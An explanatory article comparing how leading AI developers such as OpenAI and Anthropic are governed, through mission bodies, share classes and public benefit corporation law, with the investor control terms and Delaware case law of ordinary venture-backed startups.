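# Corporate governance of AI labs compared with ordinary venture-backed startups

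## How companies are controlled, and which AI labs are built differently

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determines who runs a company, who can replace them and whose interests they must serve. In a venture-backed startup, the founders and investors usually hold power, and both own shares that gain value when the company does well. Two of the largest AI developers depart from this pattern. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of the company that makes ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust whose members own no stock in the company elects a majority of the directors. Other leading developers, including Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, have no such body.

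These arrangements now govern very large companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the buyers of those shares cannot outvote the founders or the trust.

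### Stockholders, directors and officers

Stockholders own a corporation's shares, directors sit on its board and oversee it, and officers, led by the chief executive, run it from day to day. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business under the direction of the board, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Stockholders cannot order the board to launch or delay a product. Some major transactions need their consent as well as the board's approval, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. An Open Casebook text on corporate law describes their oversight of the business as otherwise "attenuated".

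Stockholders elect the board of directors and can remove its members. The board hires, oversees and can dismiss the chief executive, who hires the managers. A stockholder who can elect and remove a majority of the directors can therefore indirectly control almost any decision in the company. If the directors refuse to sell the business or replace its chief executive, that stockholder can replace them with directors who will. This is why the power to elect and remove directors is the central control right, and why most fights over a company become fights over board seats.

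A company's board usually decides whether to remove the chief executive, and controlling shareholders "rely on their power to replace the board", according to the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk, quoted in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026). Bebchuk was commenting on an exception at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which told prospective investors that only holders of its Class B shares could remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Musk's own Class B votes in effect make that his decision.

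A mission body that elects directors also has limited power over the chief executive, because it must act through those directors. Anthropic's trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It elects four of the seven directors, so it would have to rely on those four to vote him out, or replace them with people who would. Even a board with clear authority to dismiss a chief executive can struggle to use it. OpenAI's board did not answer to stockholders, as TIME recounted in May 2024. It dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back five days later after pressure from Microsoft, venture investors and staff.

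Every director owes a fiduciary duty, no matter who elected them. This is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for those the law says the company serves. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors owe it to the corporation and its stockholders, according to *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers.

### Votes and money

A company's charter, also called its certificate of incorporation, is the public document that sets its purpose, its classes of shares and the rights of each class. Founders and employees usually hold common stock, which carries a vote and a claim on whatever value remains after all prior claims are paid. Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which adds rights such as an earlier claim on the money from a sale of the company.

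A charter can also reserve board seats for a particular class. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, interprets Anthropic's charter before the listing as giving two seats to the common holders, who had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The preferred holders had one seat and the trust had four. Without the trust's seats, this would be a typical startup board, with two founders and a director the investors chose.

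Shares can carry votes without a financial stake. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document companies file before selling shares to the public, the trust's Class T share and the co-founders' Class F share carry votes but no economic rights. Anthropic's Class N shares, which mostly belong to strategic business partners, have the same economic rights as the public's Class A shares but no vote except where the law requires one. Supervoting shares carry economic rights and more votes than the economic stake alone would bring. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) assigns ten votes to each Class B share and one to each Class A share. Musk was to control 85% of the vote after the listing, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*.

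### Why give control to people with no stake?

Anthropic explained its reasons in the post that introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate contracts that reflect the risks they run, but the general public has no contract with the company. When a factory pollutes a river or a bank's failure spreads through the financial system, outsiders suffer harm they never agreed to, which economists call an externality. Yet only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock, so the board has strong reasons to favour stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic concluded that the larger the externality, the less this arrangement can serve the public, and it expected AI to produce externalities of unprecedented size, from economic disruption to threats to all of humanity.

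This conflict arises, for example, when companies compete on speed. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that a company gains a clear economic advantage from time in the market with the best model, but that the longer its researchers test a finished model, the more confident they can be that a launch is safe. If a company delays a model for a month of further tests, its stockholders lose a month of sales. If it skips the tests and the model does serious damage, the stockholders will also suffer, through lawsuits and lost customers, but much of the harm may fall on people who would have gained little from the earlier launch.

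Anthropic says that most of its daily decisions serve both the public benefit and commercial success, and that it needs revenue to build the powerful models whose safety it studies. It expected the trust to deal with extreme events and long-range questions, not ordinary business.

The argument also doesn't show that a company's boardroom is the right place for the remedy. Governments usually address pollution and banking risk through regulation and liability, which bind every firm in an industry. Anthropic had already responded to this objection by saying that the technology was moving so fast that laws and social norms had yet to catch up. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted as OpenAI directors to dismiss Altman, praised private efforts in an article for *The Economist* that TIME quoted, but argued that without outside oversight such self-regulation would be unenforceable under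 the pressure of profit. The two positions are partly compatible, since a company can restrain itself while it waits for laws. But its restraint doesn't stop a rival with an ordinary board from launching first.

### The legal forms

The public benefit corporation (PBC) is the smallest departure from the ordinary corporation. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors of a PBC may consider more than those of an ordinary corporation, but stockholders still elect them. Israel called the form "a flexibility, not a mandate" in his interview with TIME, and he knew of no way for the public to sue a board that neglected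 the mission.

A nonprofit corporation has a board but no owners. It can earn any amount of money, but it must spend that money on its purpose and cannot pay it out as profit. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with those of California and Delaware before completing its restructuring in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Since the restructuring, OpenAI has consisted of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation that runs the business.

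A purpose trust holds property to carry out a stated purpose, rather than to benefit named people as an ordinary trust does, and its trustees must use their powers for that purpose. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, with the same purpose as the company. Its key asset is a single Class T share.

A mission guardian is a body that holds power over a company to protect its stated mission and has no stake in its profits. Anthropic's trust fits this definition closely. The OpenAI Foundation fits it less well, because it held 26% of OpenAI Group at the restructuring, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. It also has a warrant, a contractual right to more shares, which pays off if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation has no owners who could keep these gains, and the money would go to charitable work, so it does not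 have a profit stake in the way an investor does. But if its board halted a lucrative product for safety reasons, it might also shrink the Foundation's endowment, a loss that Anthropic's trustees would not face.

### What "independent" means

Both companies stress that the members of their mission bodies are independent. "Independent" has at least three meanings in corporate governance, and a director can meet one without meeting the others.

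Stock exchanges define an independent director chiefly as one who is independent of the company and its management. Nasdaq ordinarily requires a majority of the board to be independent, but it exempts controlled companies, in which one holder has over half the votes for directors. Dastin, Kerber and Wang (2026) reported in *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control* that Tesla, Musk's car company, lists a majority of its nine directors as independent by Nasdaq's standards. In 2024, a judge nonetheless cancelled Musk's $56 billion pay package, ruling that the board had lacked independence when it approved the award in 2018. Musk won the package back the following year, but the case shows that a court's view of independence can differ greatly from an exchange's.

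Someone can be independent of a company's managers but not of its investors. A partner in a venture fund, for example, may have no tie to the managers and still have every reason to think first of the fund's return. When Anthropic's trust appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of both its management and its investors.

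In the strictest sense, independence means having no financial stake in the outcome. Someone with no link to the founders or the funds may still own shares and lose money if the price falls. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity, but that rule doesn't cover the seven directors, who are different people. A majority of the directors are independent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, but by the exchange's definition. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic, as a controlled company, has also put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations.

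OpenAI has called every director of the OpenAI Foundation except Altman independent, meaning independent of management. But most of them also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, the company the Foundation controls, and only those who don't are independent of that board. The Foundation appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board and attends the Group's as a non-voting observer, according to the Foundation.

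### Eight developers compared

The table describes the companies as of late 2026. Besides those already introduced, it includes Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet; Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, startups founded by former OpenAI executives; and the French developer Mistral. "Unconfirmed" means that an entry still needs checking, not that the company keeps the information private.

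| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who holds most votes | Mission guardian | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit's control | OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | Unconfirmed; no holder had a majority of the equity in October 2025 | Yes, the OpenAI Foundation, which also holds equity | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, listed | Trust elects four of seven; stockholders elect the rest | Co-founders' company, 50.1% on general matters | Yes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic; The Tech Portal |
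| xAI, within SpaceX | Texas corporation, listed | Class B holders elect a majority; both classes elect the rest | Elon Musk, 85% | None | SpaceX; Semafor |
| Meta | Listed company; state of incorporation unconfirmed | Stockholders | Mark Zuckerberg, a majority | None | Dastin and colleagues |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | |
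| Thinking Machines Lab | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | |
| Mistral | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | |

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest owner or voter does not choose the board. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group at the restructuring, slightly more than the Foundation, yet the Foundation alone appoints directors. It may not be the only party that can remove them, because the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, calls the right to dismiss directors "non-exclusive". Anthropic's co-founders control a bare majority of general votes, but that majority can fill only three of the seven board seats.

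CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* reported that SpaceX took over xAI in 2026. Neither SpaceX nor Meta has a mission guardian. At each company, the chief executive alone can decide who is elected to the board that oversees him. Dastin and colleagues noted that Meta has kept a majority of independent directors, although as a controlled company it doesn't have to. Those directors may well give Zuckerberg unwelcome advice, but they need his votes to keep their seats.

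## How investors gain control of an ordinary startup

Venture investors usually buy minority stakes in a startup over several funding rounds, and in each round they negotiate contract rights beyond the votes their shares carry. Early on, the founders may own most of the stock and still need the investors' consent to issue new shares or sell the company. After several rounds, the investors often hold a majority of the board seats too.

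Lawyers seldom write these contracts from scratch. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the American venture industry's trade association, publishes free templates that many negotiations start from, according to Baker Donelson's *NVCA Revises Model Forms Post-Moelis Ruling*. NVCA (2025) announced new versions of five of them in October 2025: the charter and the agreements on stock purchases, investors' rights, voting, and founders' share sales. According to NVCA's *Model Legal Documents*, the templates avoid bias towards either side. They also leave many of the key numbers blank, so they show more about which terms the parties negotiate than about which side gets the better deal.

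### Preferred stock and the liquidation preference

Suppose a startup's founders and employees hold 7.5 million shares of common stock, and an investor pays $20 million for 2.5 million new preferred shares, or $8 each. The investor now owns 25% of the company, and the price implies that the whole company is worth $80 million.

Preferred stock usually carries a liquidation preference, the right to collect a set sum before common holders receive anything from a sale or winding-up. If the company later sells for less than its valuation when the investor bought in, the investor's preferred shares will therefore probably earn more than the founders' common shares. NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, the template for a charter, makes the common holders' voting, dividend and liquidation rights subject to those of the preferred holders.

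A "one times" preference equals the price the investor paid, here $20 million. If it is non-participating, the investor must choose between taking the $20 million and converting its shares to common stock, which would bring it 25% of the proceeds. A participating preference would let it collect the $20 million and then share the rest with the common holders. On a $40 million sale, the investor would receive $25 million with a participating preference and $20 million with a non-participating one.

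Non-participating liquidation preferences are the most common kind, according to Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers. Figures from the law firm Cooley for the second quarter of 2025, cited in GoingVC's blog post *Term Sheet Provisions VCs Must Pay Attention To*, show that the preference was one times the investment in 98% of deals and non-participating in 95%.

Under these usual terms, the investor in the example should convert only if the company sells for more than $80 million, the price at which a 25% share is worth $20 million. At any price between $20 million and $80 million, the investor collects $20 million and the common holders get the rest.

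### A sale or a gamble

Now suppose a buyer offers $40 million for the company. The founders would rather refuse and build a new product, which is equally likely to make the company worth $100 million or nothing.

| Outcome | Investor | Common holders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale now | $20m | $20m | $40m |
| Product succeeds | $25m | $75m | $100m |
| Product fails | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Average value of the gamble | $12.5m | $37.5m | $50m |

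The gamble is worth $10 million more than the sale in total, but the investor would receive $7.5 million less from it on average. The preference causes this disagreement. If the investor held common stock, it would receive $10 million from the sale and an average of $12.5 million from the gamble, so it would side with the founders.

An investor in control may sell too early, and founders in control may gamble when they should sell. For all shareholders combined, the gamble is worth more than the sale when its chance of success is above 40%. The investor wants the gamble only above 80%, because it means giving up a certain $20 million for a chance at $25 million. The common holders want it at anything above about 27%.

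The example assumes that everyone cares only about average outcomes. A founder whose whole wealth is in the company might prefer a share of a guaranteed $20 million to a 50% chance of nothing. The two sides could also negotiate. If the founders promised the investor $45 million out of a $100 million success, the gamble would be worth $22.5 million to the investor and $27.5 million to common holders, more than either would get from the sale. But they would have to agree on the odds of success, and founders who want to keep going have good reason to exaggerate them.

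### Board seats and vetoes

With 25% of the votes, the investor cannot make the company accept the $40 million. The investor's influence depends on the other terms it has negotiated, starting with board seats.

NVCA's *Voting Agreement* (2025) includes a sample board on which preferred stockholders elect one director, common stockholders elect two, and all stockholders together elect any others. The stockholders agree in advance whom to vote for. An investor names the preferred director. Founders and other large common stockholders who still work at the company choose one common director, and the chief executive takes the other common seat. These directors then agree on another member, the "Mutual Director", who has no ties to the company or any investor.

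One board seat belongs to whoever is chief executive. If the board dismisses a founder as chief executive, the stockholders must remove that founder from the board and elect the successor. A later board might have two investor directors, a mutual director and two founders, one of whom is chief executive. If the mutual director sides with the investors, they can dismiss the chief executive by three votes to two. The successor they choose then takes the seat, leaving the founders with one vote in five.

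A founder could ask for a board seat reserved for them by name. The notes in the National Venture Capital Association's template advise care with such clauses, because the named person may be able to stay on the board for as long as they like. One alternative in the template lets the founder keep the seat only while employed by the company, and a majority of the board may control that employment.

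Investors also negotiate protective provisions, which let a class of investors veto listed decisions. According to Chambers, these typically include mergers, dividends and issuing new shares that would rank equal to or ahead of the investors' own. If a company acts without the required consent, the action is void from the start, according to Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet*, which adds that the list tends to grow as a company raises more money.

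The directors a fund names must serve all the stockholders, so companies and investors think carefully about which decisions go to a stockholder vote instead of the board, as Chambers points out. A fund that votes its own shares is generally freer to follow its own interest.

A veto can put pressure on the founders to sell, though it can't force them to. Suppose the new product needs another $10 million, and the only willing backer wants shares that rank ahead of the existing preferred stock. The first investor can block the deal by refusing consent, and the founders may then have to choose between the sale and running out of cash.

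### When the company needs more money

Investors can usually see a cash shortage coming because they typically have the right to receive regular financial statements and the annual budget. NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) is the template for these information rights. An investor with a director on the board often knows more.

If the company then has to sell shares for less than the first investor paid, an anti-dilution clause limits that investor's loss. It lowers the conversion price, the price at which preferred stock turns into common stock, so that each preferred share converts into more common shares. Suppose the company sells 2.5 million new shares at $4 each. Without the clause, the first investor's stake would fall from 25% to 20%. The harshest version, a full ratchet, would cut the investor's conversion price from $8 to $4, so its $20 million would convert into 5 million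 shares, a third of the company.

A weighted-average clause, the more usual kind, takes account of how many cheap shares the company sells:

New conversion price = old price × (existing shares + shares the new money would have bought at the old price) ÷ (existing shares + new shares)

In the example, this is $8 × (10 million + 1.25 million) ÷ (10 million + 2.5 million), or $7.20. The first investor's stock now converts into about 2.78 million shares, or 21.7% of the company. The common holders keep 58.7%, compared with 60% without the clause and 50% under a full ratchet. Preferred holders usually get one vote for each common share their stock would convert into, so the clause affects control as well as money.

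Some investors also pay in stages, or tranches, as the company reaches agreed milestones. The October 2025 templates added standard terms for this. Foley's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates*, a law firm's guide, raises the questions of who decides whether the company has launched the agreed product and what happens if the investor's own vetoes prevent the launch. NVCA's sample terms for a missed milestone include partial payment, more time or a period for renegotiation, according to Mondaq's *Milestone Money*. A company that has already hired staff expecting the next payment will be in a weak position to renegotiate. The conditions can extend far beyond product launches. SoftBank, for example, made part of its 2025 investment in OpenAI depend on the company's restructuring.

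Some clauses penalise investors who stop putting in money. Foley's guide describes an optional term that converts an investor's preferred stock into common stock if the investor fails to fund a tranche it promised. The investor then loses its liquidation preference, anti-dilution protection and vetoes on those shares. The "pay-to-play" clause in NVCA's charter template does much the same to investors who don't put enough money into certain later rounds.

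### The power to force a sale

A drag-along clause requires all the stockholders who signed it to join a sale of the company once certain groups have approved the sale. NVCA's voting agreement lists three possible groups, and the parties choose which of them must approve: a chosen percentage of the preferred holders, a majority of the common stock held by people who still work at the company, and the board. According to NVCA's notes, the clause is mainly used to stop small holders from obstructing a deal that most stockholders support, and it isn't generally meant to let investors force a sale alone.

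A drag-along clause can give investors the power to force a sale. CRV's *Drag-Along Rights*, a venture firm's guide for founders, warns that under an investor-friendly early draft, one fund with barely more than half of the preferred stock could trigger a sale. In an example where an investor owns 25% of the company and holds all of the preferred stock, such a clause could let that investor require the founders to sell their shares to the buyer in a $40 million deal.

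The clause in NVCA's template also protects the stockholders it binds. Holders of the same class must receive the same amount per share, and only the company's officers, directors and employees can be required to sign a non-compete agreement. But the proceeds must follow the order of the liquidation preferences, so founders can be required to vote for a sale that pays them nothing.

Stockholders who sign the template also give up appraisal, the right to have a court set the value of their shares, and promise not to sue the investors or directors over the sale. According to NVCA's notes, the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, has enforced such a promise except against claims of intentional wrongdoing by the investors who forced the sale. In an earlier case, in 2017, the court declined to enforce one.

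### In re Trados

The conflict between selling a company and gambling on its future went to trial in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013), which the Court of Chancery decided. Trados, a translation software company, had taken money from several venture funds since 2000. In 2005 it sold itself to a competitor, SDL, for $60 million, and its common stockholders received nothing.

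By the time of the sale, unpaid dividends of 8% a year had raised the preferred holders' liquidation preference to $57.9 million. That would have left $2.1 million for the common holders, but the board had also adopted a bonus plan that gave managers the first 13% of the price.

| Recipient | What each received | Without the bonus plan |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, under the plan | $7.8m | $0 |
| Preferred holders | $52.2m | $57.9m |
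| Common holders | $0 | $2.1m |

The managers' bonus plan took about a tenth of what the preferred holders were owed and everything the common holders would have received. The directors had adopted it because they worried that the managers had too little reason to pursue a sale when nearly all of the proceeds would go to the preferred holders. The plan also deducted from managers' bonuses anything they received as stockholders, so managers who owned common stock had little reason to bargain for a payment to common holders.

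Venture funds had designated five of the seven directors who became defendants. The other two were the chief executive, Joseph Campbell, and a founder, Jochen Hummel, who both had a share in the bonus plan. The venture firm Sequoia had invested $13 million in another company, which Trados later bought. In 2003, Sameer Gandhi, a Sequoia partner and Trados director, told his colleagues that they could do little more than "hope to recover a portion of invested capital". Sequoia by then valued its stake at $3.8 million. It was due to receive $4.4 million from the sale.

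The funds used many of the powers in the model contracts. The holders of the first series of preferred stock could veto new shares, changes to the number of directors and any change of control. In April 2004 the board dismissed the chief executive and told Hummel, his temporary replacement, to consult two of the funds' directors before taking any important action. It then hired Campbell, who had recently sold another software company. When Campbell asked the funds for more capital that September, they all declined.

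Campbell borrowed money instead, and in the last quarter of 2004 Trados reported record revenue of $8.7 million and a record profit of $1.1 million. In February 2005, Campbell gave the board a plan to raise annual revenue from $30 million to $50 million by 2007. He later testified that the board discussed it for about fifteen minutes. None of the funds wanted to finance the plan, and later that month Campbell and SDL's chief executive agreed on the price.

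Marc Christen, who held about 5% of the common stock, sued, arguing that the directors should have kept the company independent and tried to create some value for common holders. When the preferred holders' contract leaves directors a choice, Delaware law generally requires them to put common holders first. Because most of Trados's directors were not both disinterested and independent, Laster required them to prove that the sale was entirely fair in both process and price.

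The judge found the process unfair and criticised the directors' evidence as contradictory and in places less than credible. But he ruled that the price was fair and that the directors had not breached their duties. He concluded that, under Trados's business plan, the common stock had no economic value before the sale, so its holders lost nothing when they received no payment. Business Valuation Update's *Chancery Trusts DCF to Home In on Common Stock Value* (2013) reports that the court relied on a discounted cash flow analysis, which estimates what a company's future cash is worth today.

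The finding on price makes Trados different from the worked example, where the gamble was worth $37.5 million to common holders. The finding is also open to question, because stock with any chance of a future payout usually has some value, and without the bonus plan this sale would have paid common holders $2.1 million. But waiting would have helped them only if Trados's value grew faster than the preference, and its investors had refused to fund that growth.

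Laster also considered a rule, favoured by some scholars, that directors should maximise the combined value of the preferred and common stock. In the worked example, that rule would require the gamble only when the chance of success was above 40%. Laster rejected it, partly because he saw no reason to count preferred holders' contract rights but not those of creditors, employees or customers. Under his own standard, a board that looked only at the common holders' average return would take the gamble at a 30% chance of success, even though a sale would be worth more in total.

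Berger (2013) wrote in *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Trados Transaction as Entirely Fair* that Trados's situation was common for venture-backed companies, though Berger had represented the directors. The directors won, but only eight years after Christen first went to court. The case still influences how lawyers write contracts. In a note added to its voting agreement in October 2025, NVCA warns that making board approval a condition of a drag-along can create fiduciary risks because of *Trados*.

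### How control of the board shifts

The most detailed evidence on how often investors come to control boards is from *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025), which uses data on when different kinds of directors joined and left venture-backed startups. It found that entrepreneurs control the typical board when it forms. After the second financing, the median board has an independent director with a tie-breaking vote. Venture investors take control at later stages, around the fourth round according to ECGI's summary of the research, *Board Dynamics over Startup Life Cycle*. Stealth Agents, a vendor that cites the study, reports a sample of 7,201 startups, but this figure is second-hand.

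According to an earlier version of the paper, the average board over a company's life had 4.4 members, of whom about 2 came from venture funds, 1.7 were executives and 0.8 were independent. In about 33% of the observations, neither the investors nor the entrepreneurs had a majority. By their fourth round, 63% of the startups had had an independent director.

The investors' growing ownership only partly explains the shift in control. According to ECGI's summary, the founder's ideas also become less important as the company matures and begins to develop its product. On this view, founders and investors may both benefit when control changes hands, and Ewens and Malenko found that the pattern fits leading theories of how financing contracts divide control. But founders may not welcome the result even though they agreed to the terms, because they may have accepted an investor majority when no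 one would fund the company without it.

The independent seat matters most in the middle rounds, when founders and investors are evenly balanced on the board. The two sides together choose this director, who is affiliated with neither. Ewens and Malenko found that independent directors were especially common where the potential for conflict between founders and investors was greater, which suggests that the seat is partly a way to settle disputes the two sides expect to have. In the sale-or-gamble example, with the other directors evenly split, the independent director would decide whether the company sold.

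The tie-breaking independent director can become less secure as investors gain board seats. Under NVCA's template, all the other directors must agree on who fills this seat, but a majority of them can demand that person's removal. Once investors hold that majority, they can remove an independent director who sides with the founders, although they still need the founders' agreement on a replacement.

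A startup's independent director has a narrower role than Anthropic's trustees, because the director only decides between two groups that both own stock in the company.

### Do founders in hot markets keep control?

Some people in the industry would say this picture is out of date, at least for the most sought-after companies. When many funds want to invest in the same startup, its founders can reject any fund that asks for too much control. Anthropic fits this argument, since before its listing the preferred holders had only one board seat despite having invested billions of dollars. Some founders go further and keep supervoting shares.

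Cooley's recent figures are also favourable to founders, since few investors obtained more than a one-times preference or the right to participate. But the figures cover how investors and founders divide the money from a sale, not who controls the board. Even these mild terms can set investors against founders, as in the sale-or-gamble example, where the investor held a one-times, non-participating preference.

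CRV's guide suggests that founders' protections weaken over time. Founders most often have a veto over a drag-along in the first rounds, and less often in later ones. This fits the shift that Ewens and Malenko found, though neither source shows what founders of the leading AI companies can get today.

Founders' bargaining power also depends on whether they can find money elsewhere. Trados's revenue grew by 25% in 2003, but the company was still losing money, and a year later none of its venture funds would invest more. Founders who win a board majority in a strong market keep it when the market weakens, unless the company needs cash and new investors demand board seats in return.

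## What directors owe, and to whom

Every director, whether a founder or a partner at a venture fund, owes fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to act as a reasonably prudent person would in their position, according to Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*. In practice, this mostly means learning the important facts before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests ahead of their own.

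Neither duty defines the goal directors should pursue. That goal depends on the company's legal form, and it differs between an ordinary startup, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

Delaware courts also distinguish the standard of conduct, which is what directors should do, from the standard of review, which is how strictly a court checks whether they did it. Courts usually check lightly, so directors can fall well short of the standard of conduct and still win in court. Giving directors a new legal goal may therefore change little about what anyone can force a board to do.

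### Ordinary corporations

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to maximise its long-term value for the benefit of its stockholders. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, trace this wording to *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a 2024 case in which an investor in Meta argued unsuccessfully that its directors should also count the harm their decisions did to the rest of his portfolio. Directors may consider other groups "only instrumentally", a phrase Greco and Guarnera take from the *Trados* ruling. A board can pay employees more to keep them, or test a product for longer to avoid lawsuits, but it cannot treat the welfare of employees or outsiders as a goal in itself.

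Courts apply the business judgment rule to most decisions. They don't second-guess directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the outcome. To show that a board was uninformed, a stockholder usually has to show gross negligence, not just an ordinary mistake. A judge would therefore almost never ask whether a company launched a product a month too early or spent too much on testing it.

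The best-known limit on this freedom comes from a dispute over craigslist, the classified advertising website. Craigslist was a for-profit corporation, but it charged only for job listings in some cities and apartment listings in New York. In 2004 eBay spent $32 million to buy the 28.4% stake held by one of craigslist's three stockholders. The other two, the founder Craig Newmark and the chief executive James Buckmaster, each received $8 million of that money. In 2007 eBay launched a rival website, as its agreement with them allowed.

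When eBay then refused to sell its shares, Newmark and Buckmaster used their control of the board against it. They adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which restricted eBay from buying more shares and made its existing shares harder to sell. They staggered the board's elections so that eBay could no longer elect a director alone. They also offered new shares to any stockholder who gave craigslist the first right to buy their stock. Both men accepted and eBay declined, so eBay's stake fell to 24.9%.

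In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster* (2010), Chandler, the chief judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, cancelled the poison pill and the share offer but let the staggered elections stand. Newmark and Buckmaster had argued that the pill would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to an owner who would charge for more listings. Chandler replied that concern for people other than stockholders "must lead at some point to value for stockholders", and that the two men had not seriously tried to prove that it did. Because craigslist was a for-profit corporation, he could not accept a policy that admittedly sought not to maximise its economic value for its stockholders.

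The ruling is narrower than that line suggests. Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for more listings, and he noted that the two men could preserve its culture for as long as they held a majority. He reviewed the pill more strictly than an everyday business decision because directors can use takeover defences to protect themselves. The two men had to prove that they were responding reasonably to a genuine threat, and he found that their actual aim was to punish eBay for competing. He wrote that, under the business judgment rule, the court would not question a rational judgment that higher wages, a charitable gift or a particular culture would ultimately benefit stockholders.

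Directors have less freedom when they sell control of the company. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court required them to seek the best price reasonably available, and courts now generally examine whether the sale process was reasonable. Stockholders who sell for cash give up any share of future profits, so directors cannot defend a lower price by pointing to the company's long-term prospects.

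Suppose an AI developer receives two equally reliable cash offers, one for $50 billion from a buyer who would keep its safety team and one for $55 billion from a buyer who would disband it. If the developer is an ordinary corporation and its board decides to sell, the board has to take the $55 billion offer.

### Public benefit corporations

Under sections 362 and 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, PBC directors must balance the interests of stockholders, those of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named public benefit. Under section 362, a PBC is also meant to operate responsibly and sustainably.

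Practical Law (2020) lists employees, creditors, customers and suppliers as examples of people materially affected. The statute doesn't limit the group to people who deal with the company, so an AI developer's board would probably also have to consider the victims of a cyberattack carried out with its model.

The public benefit named in a company's charter is a separate interest, and serving it doesn't always require caution. In its original 2021 charter, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic promised to "responsibly develop and maintain" advanced AI for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Later versions replaced those aims with humanity's long-term benefit but kept the promise to develop AI. Anthropic's directors could therefore argue that either a launch or a delay serves its public benefit.

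The statute doesn't rank the three interests, set a minimum for any of them, or require directors to give them equal weight. Under Section 365(b), a director's balancing decision satisfies the duty to the company and its stockholders if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because a decision affects them or because they would share in the public benefit. The board must consider the victims of the cyberattack, but if it doesn't, the PBC statute gives those victims no claim against the directors.

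Section 365(c) adds two protections for directors. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing, unless it would at an ordinary corporation. A director whose wealth is mostly in the company's shares can therefore vote to launch a lucrative model and still count as disinterested. Without a conflict, a failure to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter makes it so. This second protection matters because many charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Delaware doesn't let charters excuse disloyalty or bad faith.

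Delaware created the PBC in 2013, but its courts did not rule on the duties of PBC directors until July 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that finances student loans. *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, reports that MPower was running short of the cash its debt agreements required it to hold. Two lenders that already owned about 25.5% of its common stock offered new loans. In return, they wanted the right to convert their debt into shares at a discount to the company's last valuation, which would raise their stake to nearly 85%.

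A committee of three directors hired its own advisers, looked for better offers and approved the deal without a stockholder vote. Other stockholders, whose combined share could fall from 74.5% to 15%, sued the committee for not searching harder.

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case. He held that *Revlon*'s duty to seek the best price doesn't bind PBC directors, because it would contradict their duty to balance. He left open whether a court should still check that the balance they struck was within a reasonable range.

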